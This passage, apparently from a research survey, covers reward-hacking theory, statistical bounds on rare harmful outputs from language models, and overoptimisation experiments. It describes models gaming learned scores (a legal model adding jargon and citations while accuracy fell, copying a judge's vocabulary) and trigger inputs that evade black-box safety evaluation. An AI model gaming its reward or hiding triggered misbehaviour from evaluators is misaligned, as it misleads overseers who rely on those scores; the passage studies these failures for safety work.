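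A milder remedy is to assign unlogged actions the lowest possible reward, which is the crudest form of pessimism. Plain importance sampling already does this when that reward is 0.

Sachdeva and colleagues recommend excluding policies that take unlogged actions more than a chosen share of the time. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the limit is 20%, unlogged actions can make a policy's estimated value at most 0.2 too low. The method estimates the share from the average importance weight. It enforces the limit by adding a constant to every logged reward, which makes logged actions more attractive, and adjusting the constant until the average weight is high enough.

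Limiting how often the policy could choose unlogged actions worked well in tests on image-classification and credit-card data, even when rewards ranged from −1 to 0. Forbidding those actions entirely did poorly, probably because it often removed the best actions. With the recommended method, the policy classified about 88% of test images correctly when 43% of actions were unlogged, and about 85% when 81% were.

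These results come from problems with few actions. The guarantee for the estimated share depends on the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to any action it takes. If that probability is 1%, a developer needs about 7.4 million records to be 95% sure that a policy respects the 20% limit, with a safety margin of five percentage points. The number of records grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability, so it is astronomical for whole texts. A language model also normally gives every response a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking no response is excluded. To apply the idea to text, a developer would need to choose a probability below which a response counts as unlogged.

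### Reward functions that are safe to optimise

Excluding policies can also make an imperfect reward function safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study proxies, reward functions that stand in for the true one. They call a proxy unhackable if a policy that scores higher than another on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward.

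Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never reverses the true order of any two of the robot's eight deterministic policies. A robot that maximises this proxy may still skip the kitchen, which gives it regret 1/3.

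This proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. It ranks cleaning only the attic on half of all days above cleaning only the kitchen every day, even though their true values are 0.5 and 1 respectively.

This is an example of the theorem Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022, that when policies can vary continuously, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or matches the true ranking. Returns are linear in occupancy, so when two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they can still vary slightly.

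On a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and differs from the true ranking, provided the policies' occupancies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added this condition to correct an earlier version of the theorem. The theorem doesn't give developers a practical method, since checking whether a proxy is unhackable requires the true reward. A neural network stored with limited precision also has finitely many settings, but they are so close together that almost any noticeable error in the proxy would probably reverse the order of some pair.

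*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if maximising the proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room half of the time, it earns 1.5 on average. The robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom earns 2, so its proxy is not hackable under this definition.

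A policy can also exploit errors in a learned model of its environment, such as a patient simulator, even if the reward function is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, when policies can vary continuously, every learned model either ranks all policies correctly, rates them all equally or puts at least one pair in the wrong order. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward function don't guarantee an environment model that is safe from exploitation.

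Small reversals may be tolerable, however. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's transition probabilities are off by at most p (in total variation distance), and the developer accepts reversals in which one of the two value gaps is no larger than h. No larger reversal is possible as long as the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

[1 + h + √((1 − h)² + 4h/p)] / 2

With h = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. Reducing p to 0.0001 raises it to 101, so a model that is 100 times as accurate is safe for only about nine times as many steps.

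## Testing a finished language model for rare harmful outputs

After training, a developer has only one model to judge and can test it directly. The number of possible responses then no longer matters, but ruling out a very rare failure still takes a very large number of tests.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can exclude every p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

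p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. The 3/ε rule for checking a reward model comes from the same calculation. After 10,000 clean tests, it limits the failure rate to 0.03%, which is much tighter than the 1.4 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality.

A run of 3,000 tests without a failure is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 1,000. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean tests, or 50,000 hours of work at a minute per response. If the model handles 100 million queries a day, a rate of one in a million still means 100 failures daily. Showing that it fails no more than once a day on average would take 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of its traffic.

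If some tests fail, the developer can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to harmful responses. For x failures in n tests, the upper limit is the p that solves

sum over k from 0 to x of (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

The upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing x or fewer failures in n trials would be 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing x or more would be 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate with at least 95% probability for any n, because it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation.

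| Failures in 3,000 tests | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.008% to 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.16% to 0.61% |

With no failures, the upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error on each side.

These limits depend on how the developer runs the tests. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, the true rate can be twice the stated limit. Retesting until a run is clean also makes the stated limit too low. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 queries, and the developer keeps making ineffective fixes and running 3,000 new tests after each. Each run has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one clean run in 20 is 64%. Allowing for 20 attempts raises the limit from 3/n to about 6/n.

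The model may also have seen the test prompts during training. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies when evaluation still works in that case. If the evaluator sees only the model's outputs on the test set, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small number of inputs account for nearly all of the distribution, which is not true of open-ended prompts. Talwar shows that a few queries on additional inputs can help for some natural distributions.

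### Asking the same question many times

A test that takes one response per prompt measures the average failure rate over prompts and responses. It provides little information about any particular prompt, because language models usually sample their words at random, and a prompt that gets a safe response once may get a harmful one later.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They compared a single response, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled responses to the same request. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful.

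| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even a small false-alarm rate would inflate the last column, since the judge could wrongly flag any of 10,000 outputs per request. Still, the ranking of two models changed with the number of samples, so a test with few samples can also mislead someone who only wants to know which model is safer.

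### When tests differ from use

The 3/n limit applies to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what can go wrong when prompts in use come from a different distribution. A model might behave safely except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share q of test prompts but a larger share u of prompts in use. These triggers can exist without anyone planting them. For example, a self-driving car might handle snow badly and its test data might contain hardly any snow, but a customer in a snowy region would encounter it on nearly every trip.

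Let G be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1. Srivastava considers an evaluator who draws n test prompts at random and sees only the outputs. However the evaluator estimates the harm in use, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(u × G / 4) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The proof compares two models. One is always safe, and the other is identical except that it misbehaves on triggers. Their average harm in use differs by at least uG. With probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ, the test set contains no triggers, so the two models give the same results and the evaluator has to report the same estimate for both. That estimate can't be close to two numbers that are uG apart. Its errors for the two models add up to at least uG, so they average at least uG/2. (This short version gives a bound twice as large as the published one, which counts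 only the errors of estimates that fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.)

Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in 100 prompts in use, and the model always does harm on triggers and never otherwise. A set of 3,000 tests has a 97% chance of including no triggers. The developer would then report a failure rate below one in 1,000, when the true rate in use is one in 100. At 100 million queries a day, that is a million failures a day. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

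A limit on how far use can differ from the tests would solve this. If no prompt is more than C times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most C times the rate in the tests, so n clean tests limit it to 3C/n. C is a coverage coefficient for prompts. In the example, C is at least 1,000, so 3,000 clean tests give no limit, and lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take at least three million.

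An evaluator can also choose each query after seeing earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered over the inputs with no pattern, because every new query has the same chance q of hitting one. After n queries, the chance of having found a trigger is at most nq, and the expected error is at least (q × G / 4) × (1 − nq) in the worst case. This bound contains q instead of u because scattered triggers are on average no more common in use than in testing. In the example, the bound is only about two in a million, much weaker than the one for random sampling. When triggers have a pattern, choosing queries can help a great deal, since someone who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow.

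A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can also help estimate how common triggers are in actual use. Suppose it detects 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. If it flags 10.8% of prompts from actual use, triggers make up (0.108 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 115,000 such prompts are enough to estimate this share to within half a percentage point, however rare triggers are in the tests.

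Under Srivastava's formula, estimating the harm itself to within α, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes 18 ln(12/δ)/(b²α²) samples each from testing and from use, where b is the probe's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. This formula doesn't contain q either, but this part of the result is doubtful. The proof treats every test prompt as evidence about harm on triggers, although in the example only about one in 11,000 of the flagged test prompts is a trigger. The developer would also have to grade responses to prompts from actual use. Somebody also has to build the probe and measure its error rates, which is hard for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

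These are worst-case results, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't show that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

### Searching the tree of possible responses

A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of any response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give the exact chance of a harmful response to that prompt, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

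Nazeri and colleagues search only the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. This total can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a guaranteed lower bound, with no confidence level attached, even if the search misses most of the harmful responses.

They tested the method on three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per run. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm ran from 0 to 5.2%. The tree search raised the lower end to about four in ten million. In a test on Phi-4, it found a lower bound of only about two in 100 trillion. Because the method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, it can prove that a model sometimes fails but cannot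 show that a model is safe.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the chance of harm from above and below by also tracking the total probability of unresolved branches. At each step, their program takes the most probable unresolved branch and either extends it by one token or, if the response is complete, checks it for harm. Suppose responses with a total probability of 60% have turned out safe and 5% harmful, leaving 35% unresolved. The chance of harm is then between 5% and 40%. These limits are valid whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one branch at a time can resolve every branch above a given probability in fewer steps.

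They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. The prompts were adversarial, so the results don't describe ordinary use. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a harmful output was above 10%, and as safe otherwise. The comparison method sampled whole responses and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, the tree search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the computation. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky with about two-thirds of the computation. Checking one prompt took about two minutes.

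Proving a prompt safe was harder than proving it risky. In the test for toxic text from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the search proved 93 prompts risky and 74 safe, and left 133 undecided. On average, 22% of the probability was unresolved, and the upper limit on harm can't be lower than the unresolved share. The search can count every continuation of a toxic opening as toxic, because later text can't undo it, but it can count a response as safe only once the response is complete.

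The search is also practical only for short responses, and these tests stopped at 16 or 32 tokens. If a model typically gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5, a particular 32-token response has a probability of about two in 10 billion, so accounting for nearly all the probability would mean checking billions of responses. The method gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, but the bound is far too loose to rule out a harm that occurs once in a million responses.

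Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning of two models predicted their answers. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, 22% for one model and 49% for the other still had more than a 10% chance of an insecure final answer. A tester who grades only the reasoning would miss these failures.

### Guarantees for many prompts

A guarantee for one prompt doesn't cover others, so certification methods usually sample prompts from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions. The user creates a graph of related questions or situations, and the program picks parts of it at random and turns them into prompts. Because the draws are independent, a Clopper–Pearson interval on the graded responses gives valid upper and lower confidence bounds on the probability of a harmful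 response under that distribution.

The published results are mostly lower bounds on failure rates, because the models did badly. In simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect responses at least 90% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical testing from the outside gives the strongest attainable guarantee for a deployed system, because methods that analyse a network's internals don't scale and need access that companies rarely give. But the guarantee covers only the prompt distribution the user specified, and Srivastava's bound applies if real prompts differ from it.

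Tree search can determine whether each sampled prompt is risky. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at least 26% of the prompt distribution is risky. The 26% figure is a lower bound because they count undecided prompts as not risky. Counting them as risky gives an upper limit of about 80%.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. A low limit on that number is an upper limit on harm. Their method has three steps:

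1. Train a predictor that estimates, from the prompt alone, how soon an unsafe response will appear.
2. Sample responses to a separate set of prompts, stopping each at an unsafe response or at a preset limit. Medical studies have the same kind of incomplete data when patients leave before the event of interest.
3. Adjust the predictor until the first unsafe response comes earlier than predicted for only about 10% of these prompts.

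For a new prompt from the same distribution, the adjusted prediction then holds with about 90% probability, even if the original predictor was poor. The responses to a prompt don't have to be independent. Davidov and colleagues also choose which prompts to sample, and how often, so that a fixed budget gives the most stable result.

The test of the method used Llama 3.2 1B, with about 99,000 sentence openings and 30 million responses, and an automatic classifier to detect toxic text. The predictions held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested, while a simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid limits at small budgets.

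The 90% is an average over prompts. If it held for each prompt separately, a prediction of 1,000 safe responses would mean that each response had at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. But the guarantee allows one prompt in ten to produce a harmful response earlier than predicted, and these could all be prompts of the same dangerous kind. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the highest predictions and assuming that the 90% still applies to them.

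### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Importance sampling can also make rare failures easier to measure. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then reweights the failures to estimate the real model's failure rate. The tester can choose the sampling policy to suit the question, unlike someone working from an old log.

Angell and colleagues found that this matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of harm near one in 10,000. Because they needed fewer responses, they could test 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk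 is low when the same request is worded differently.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested their method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, choosing events whose true probabilities they could work out independently. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at estimating how often particular tokens appear, for tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. This figure includes the computation needed to prepare the altered copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

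These figures are estimates and give neither an upper nor a lower bound on harm. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, one with probability one in a million and the other nine in a million. The altered copy makes the rarer failure 1,000 times as likely but leaves the other unchanged. In 10,000 samples, the tester would see the rarer failure about ten times and would have a 91% chance of never seeing the other. If the other never appeared, the estimate would be about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, and nothing in the samples would suggest a problem. Yang and colleagues could check for such errors because they knew the true probabilities, but a developer usually doesn't know them.

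Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take another approach. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing a bad output, then extrapolate from the highest values to predict the maximum in a much larger set of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that if p(n) is the highest probability among n prompts, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

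For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of e^−12, or about six in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has e^−9, or about one in 8,000. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the forecast assumes it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. That gives e^−6.75, or about one in 850, for 10,000 prompts and about one in 160 for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

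They tried this on several Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. In tests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information.

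A forecast that is too low a third of the time is neither an upper nor a lower bound on harm. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the model. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold, the same ratio as going from 100,000 test prompts to a day's 100 million queries. But they couldn't check forecasts for that many queries, because they would have had to generate millions or billions of test prompts.

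## Judging whether the worst case arises in trained systems

The results on safe data distributions cover every reward model whose average error is small enough, but a trained network is not an arbitrary function. It scores new texts using features learned from the texts it was trained on, so a network that is right about nearly all responses may seldom be badly wrong about a rare one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep networks to do better than the worst case, and they leave open how many of the errors seen in practice come from the failures they analyse. Their theorem about the standard procedure for language models doesn't settle whether the worst case arises in trained networks, because it also covers every reward model that fits the comparisons, including ones that no network would learn.

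### How a few features can stand in for thousands of responses

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, but the true reward depends on only two yes-or-no features. One is whether the response is dangerous (d), and the other is whether it has an emoji in place of every space (m):

reward = b + w_d × d + w_m × m

The log contains three of the four kinds of response, in equal numbers:

| Kind of response | True reward | In the log |
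|---|---|---|
| Safe, ordinary spacing | 1 | Yes |
| Dangerous, ordinary spacing | 0.1 | Yes |
| Safe, emoji spacing | 0.9 | Yes |
| Dangerous, emoji spacing | 0 | No |

The logged rewards give b = 1, w_d = −0.9 and w_m = −0.1. With these values, the formula correctly assigns a reward of 0 to dangerous responses with emoji spacing, although the log contains no such responses.

If the reward model can be any function, it can give the missing kind a reward of 2 without increasing its average error. If it must have the linear form, a dangerous response can rank highest only when the fitted w_d is 0 or more. The model then gets the gap between the first two kinds wrong by at least 0.9, so its average error over the three logged kinds is at least 0.3. The log is therefore safe at L = 0.5 for any ε below 0.3, however many responses there are.

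That guarantee no longer holds if the model has one more feature, equal to 1 only when a response is both dangerous and written with emoji. The feature is 0 throughout the log, so the data don't constrain its weight, and the fitted model can again overrate such responses. The objection from generalisation therefore depends on whether trained networks behave as if they had extra features like this one.

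There is a good reason to expect some useful generalisation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), an analysis of how reward models learn, examines the usual design, which computes a reward from a network's internal features h. If those features are fixed, one training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of any other response y by about

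c × h(y) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

where c is a positive number. A comparison can therefore lower the score of a dangerous text that shares no words with the rejected one, as long as the two have similar features. In the experiments, the implications also held when training changed the features. Implicit reward models, which read the reward off the language model's own probabilities as DPO does, generalised worse.

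Restricting the possible reward functions can also give a formal guarantee. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study data that contain only good answers, like the careful chatbot's log. They assume the true reward function belongs to a known set of N functions. If every demonstration is optimal, their method comes within α of the best policy with about (ln N)/α examples, ignoring constants. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the bound.

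For a reward function with ten 32-bit parameters, ln N is at most 222, so reducing the shortfall to 0.05 takes about 4,400 examples. With a billion parameters, the same formula gives about 440 billion examples. The assumption removes the dependence on the number of responses, but the guarantee is useful only if the set of reward functions is fairly simple. Joshi and colleagues also prove that choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, as ordinary fine-tuning does, can fail under this assumption.

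### The same data can produce different reward models

Several experiments show that retraining a network with the same data and method often noticeably changes how it scores unfamiliar responses, so the data and method together often don't determine those scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a test with five copies of a language model, each pretrained from a different random seed and then fine-tuned 20 times. Models that differed only in their seeds relied to very different degrees on shortcuts such as stereotypes.

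*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same problem in reward models. Twenty-five reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. Policies became closely tuned to the reward model used to train them, and disagreement between reward models tended to grow during training.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same comparisons scored the same responses differently, with an average variance above 4. That is a typical spread of about 2 points, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a 2-point gap between two responses means an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one. The differences weren't just constant offsets between models, which would have been harmless.

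These results weaken the objection because the data leave much undecided even for networks with the same design. But random seeds produce ordinary variation, whereas the theorems require a specific large error in a specific place. Disagreement between reward models doesn't show that any of them makes that error.

### What happens when training pursues a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true, or "gold", rewards. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

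The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward for best-of-n selection followed

d × (a − b × d)

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

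More comparisons and larger proxies led to better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more, although the test compared only two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward reached during optimisation grew very slowly with M, roughly in line with √(ln M).

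Their theory gives one explanation for the slow growth. Suppose the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy can then gain only from responses that appear in the data, and M comparisons contain at most 2M responses. The best of 2M draws is about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average. If every response is relevant to every prompt, the bound on the gain is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the bound by 37%.

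The independence assumption rules out generalisation between responses. Yet Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on new prompts with new responses, so the gains they measured must have come from generalisation. A good fit to √(ln M) therefore only weakly supports the assumption, especially since a formula with ln M fitted almost as well.

The theory also shows that missing data need not cause harm. The ideal reward model in that setting gives every unseen response the average reward, and optimising against it never lowers the expected true reward. Harm requires a reward model that gives unfamiliar responses unjustifiably high scores.

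Recent training runs show the same pattern with other kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. In a run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

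The decline was steeper in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out questions, while the answers became 86 words longer on average and gained citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

An imperfect score doesn't always lead to a rise followed by a fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so choosing the best response from a larger sample can't make the results worse on average. In another of Wahi's examples, a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

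### Measuring regret exactly

Language-model experiments can't measure regret exactly, because nobody can find the best and worst of 10^2,500 responses. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, avoided this problem by studying genetic circuits built from a fixed list of parts. He scored each of 21,362 designs with both a low-compute simulator and a more detailed reference model, then used the reference scores to calculate the exact regret of the design with the highest simulator score.

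Mean regret was 0.369 over 72 combinations of parts library, circuit type and physical measure. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six. The results were worst for growth burden, the strain that a circuit puts on its host cell. On that measure, the low-compute simulator's top-ranked design was typically at about the 55th percentile, barely better than a random choice.

Flynn then had language models propose designs, with the proxy score as feedback. Going from one round of refinement to five raised mean regret from 0.602 to 0.742. Mean regret rose similarly in an evolutionary search, from 0.605 to 0.711. Choosing the best of several independent proposals did not raise regret, which fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed at about 0.88 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

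The stronger model also had higher regret, by an average of 0.053 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.105). It found the design with the highest proxy score in 86% of runs, versus 60% for the weaker model. The higher regret differs from Gao and colleagues' result for larger policies, but the effect is small and the comparison involves only two models.

A control experiment makes it fairly clear that more search is harmful only when the wrong design scores highest. Flynn scored the same proposals against two reference measures. With more search, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 on growth burden, where the low-compute simulator's top-scoring design was poor, and fell from 0.313 to 0.199 on a measure where its top-scoring design was also the best.

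These figures are exact only for the two simulators and the designs that Flynn enumerated. The reference combines laboratory measurements of individual parts, and nobody tested the complete circuits. In the cases he checked, accounting for the order of the parts moved regret up or down by 0.273 on average, but regret never fell to zero.

### Whether safe behaviour carries over to scarce inputs

Fluri and colleagues' example of harmful answers in rare styles includes different languages, one of the best-studied cases. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safe behaviour learned in widely used languages often weakens in languages with little training data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm,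 and that safe behaviour carried over better between related languages.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured language models' internal signal associated with refusing a request and found it much weaker in several less common languages than in English. The results suggest that models can represent a harmful concept without connecting it to refusal.

These failures resemble the theorems' rare styles, but the mechanism may differ. In the theorems, training makes a harmful response more likely because the reward model overrates it, whereas safety training in the language studies may have had too little effect. The review also reports that alignment mainly helps in languages that were common in pretraining, so more safety data alone might not close the gap.

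In other tests, good behaviour carried over well:

- In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), replacing 5% of the training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour improved results on a range of alignment tests unrelated to health. One of these scores rose by 4.3 percentage points.
- *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples made a model safer even in categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the data.
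- *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained a model to stay within the permissions it had been given. It committed fewer violations on 24 new tasks, with new wordings and with separate limits for each account instead of one overall limit. When it had wider permissions, it used them.

Results for reward models and other training methods are more mixed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that alignment training placed between pretraining and the final stage carried over inconsistently to behaviours that the data did not demonstrate, and that small amounts of conflicting data later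 in training could override it.

Trained systems clearly generalise, but not reliably. Their successes are average improvements on test sets, so a model could achieve them and still badly misjudge a very rare response.

### Which failures come from missing coverage

A fall in true quality supports the theorems' explanation only if it comes from gaps in the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple way to separate the possible causes, by writing the learned reward as

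r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Here q is true quality, s is an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, and α is between 0 and 1. If every good answer in the data is confident and every bad one is hesitant, q and s are equal, so r equals q for any α and the data can't be used to determine α. If α is 0.4 and training finds a confident wrong answer, that answer scores 0.6, while a hesitant correct one scores only 0.4.

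A policy may give confident wrong answers because its training data lacked examples of them, in which case accurately labeling some would fix the problem. But if the labelers prefer such answers, more of their labels will make the problem worse. A useful test is therefore to label the policy's current responses accurately and see whether training on those labels removes the failure.

The gold-reward experiments are the best evidence for a coverage problem, because the labels in the main runs are correct by construction. Gao and colleagues also consider whether random noise in the proxy could explain their results. If the gold reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the gold reward rises by an average of 0.5 for each rise of 1 in the proxy. Such noise would shrink the average gain but couldn't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline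 mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution. The size of the reward model also affects the results, so coverage is not the whole explanation.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested the role of distribution shift more directly. Its method repeatedly refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. This significantly improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't add evidence about responses missing from the data, so the gain must have come from making better use of thin coverage, which is a milder problem than no coverage.

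Fresh data don't always prevent overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating the proxy during training brought it back into agreement with the expert model. But when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, overoptimisation returned within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from written feedback was more robust, so the amount of information in each label matters as well as which responses have labels.

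Several of the most striking failures have little to do with coverage. Flynn's simulator scores every design but doesn't represent growth burden, so running it on more designs would not help. In the legal experiment, the correlation between proxy reward and accuracy stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that the score was bad in general, not only on unusual answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a length penalty that led a model to express more confidence while its factual accuracy fell. The rubric results are harder to classify, because the criteria may have been incomplete, but the damage was greatest on questions outside the training distribution.

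In Tang and colleagues' bound, a large gap between learned and true reward can come from either poor coverage or a large reward error on the training data, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theorems might suggest, which is that optimisation often finds errors in a score and that gaps in the data cause some of those errors. Most of the experiments measure average quality, often as a drop from its peak, and they don't show a reward model with a tiny average error producing a policy with regret near 1. They don't rule this out either, because a trained reward model could have errors that lead to such a policy on responses that none of the tests produced.

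### The argument that finite evaluation makes reward hacking unavoidable

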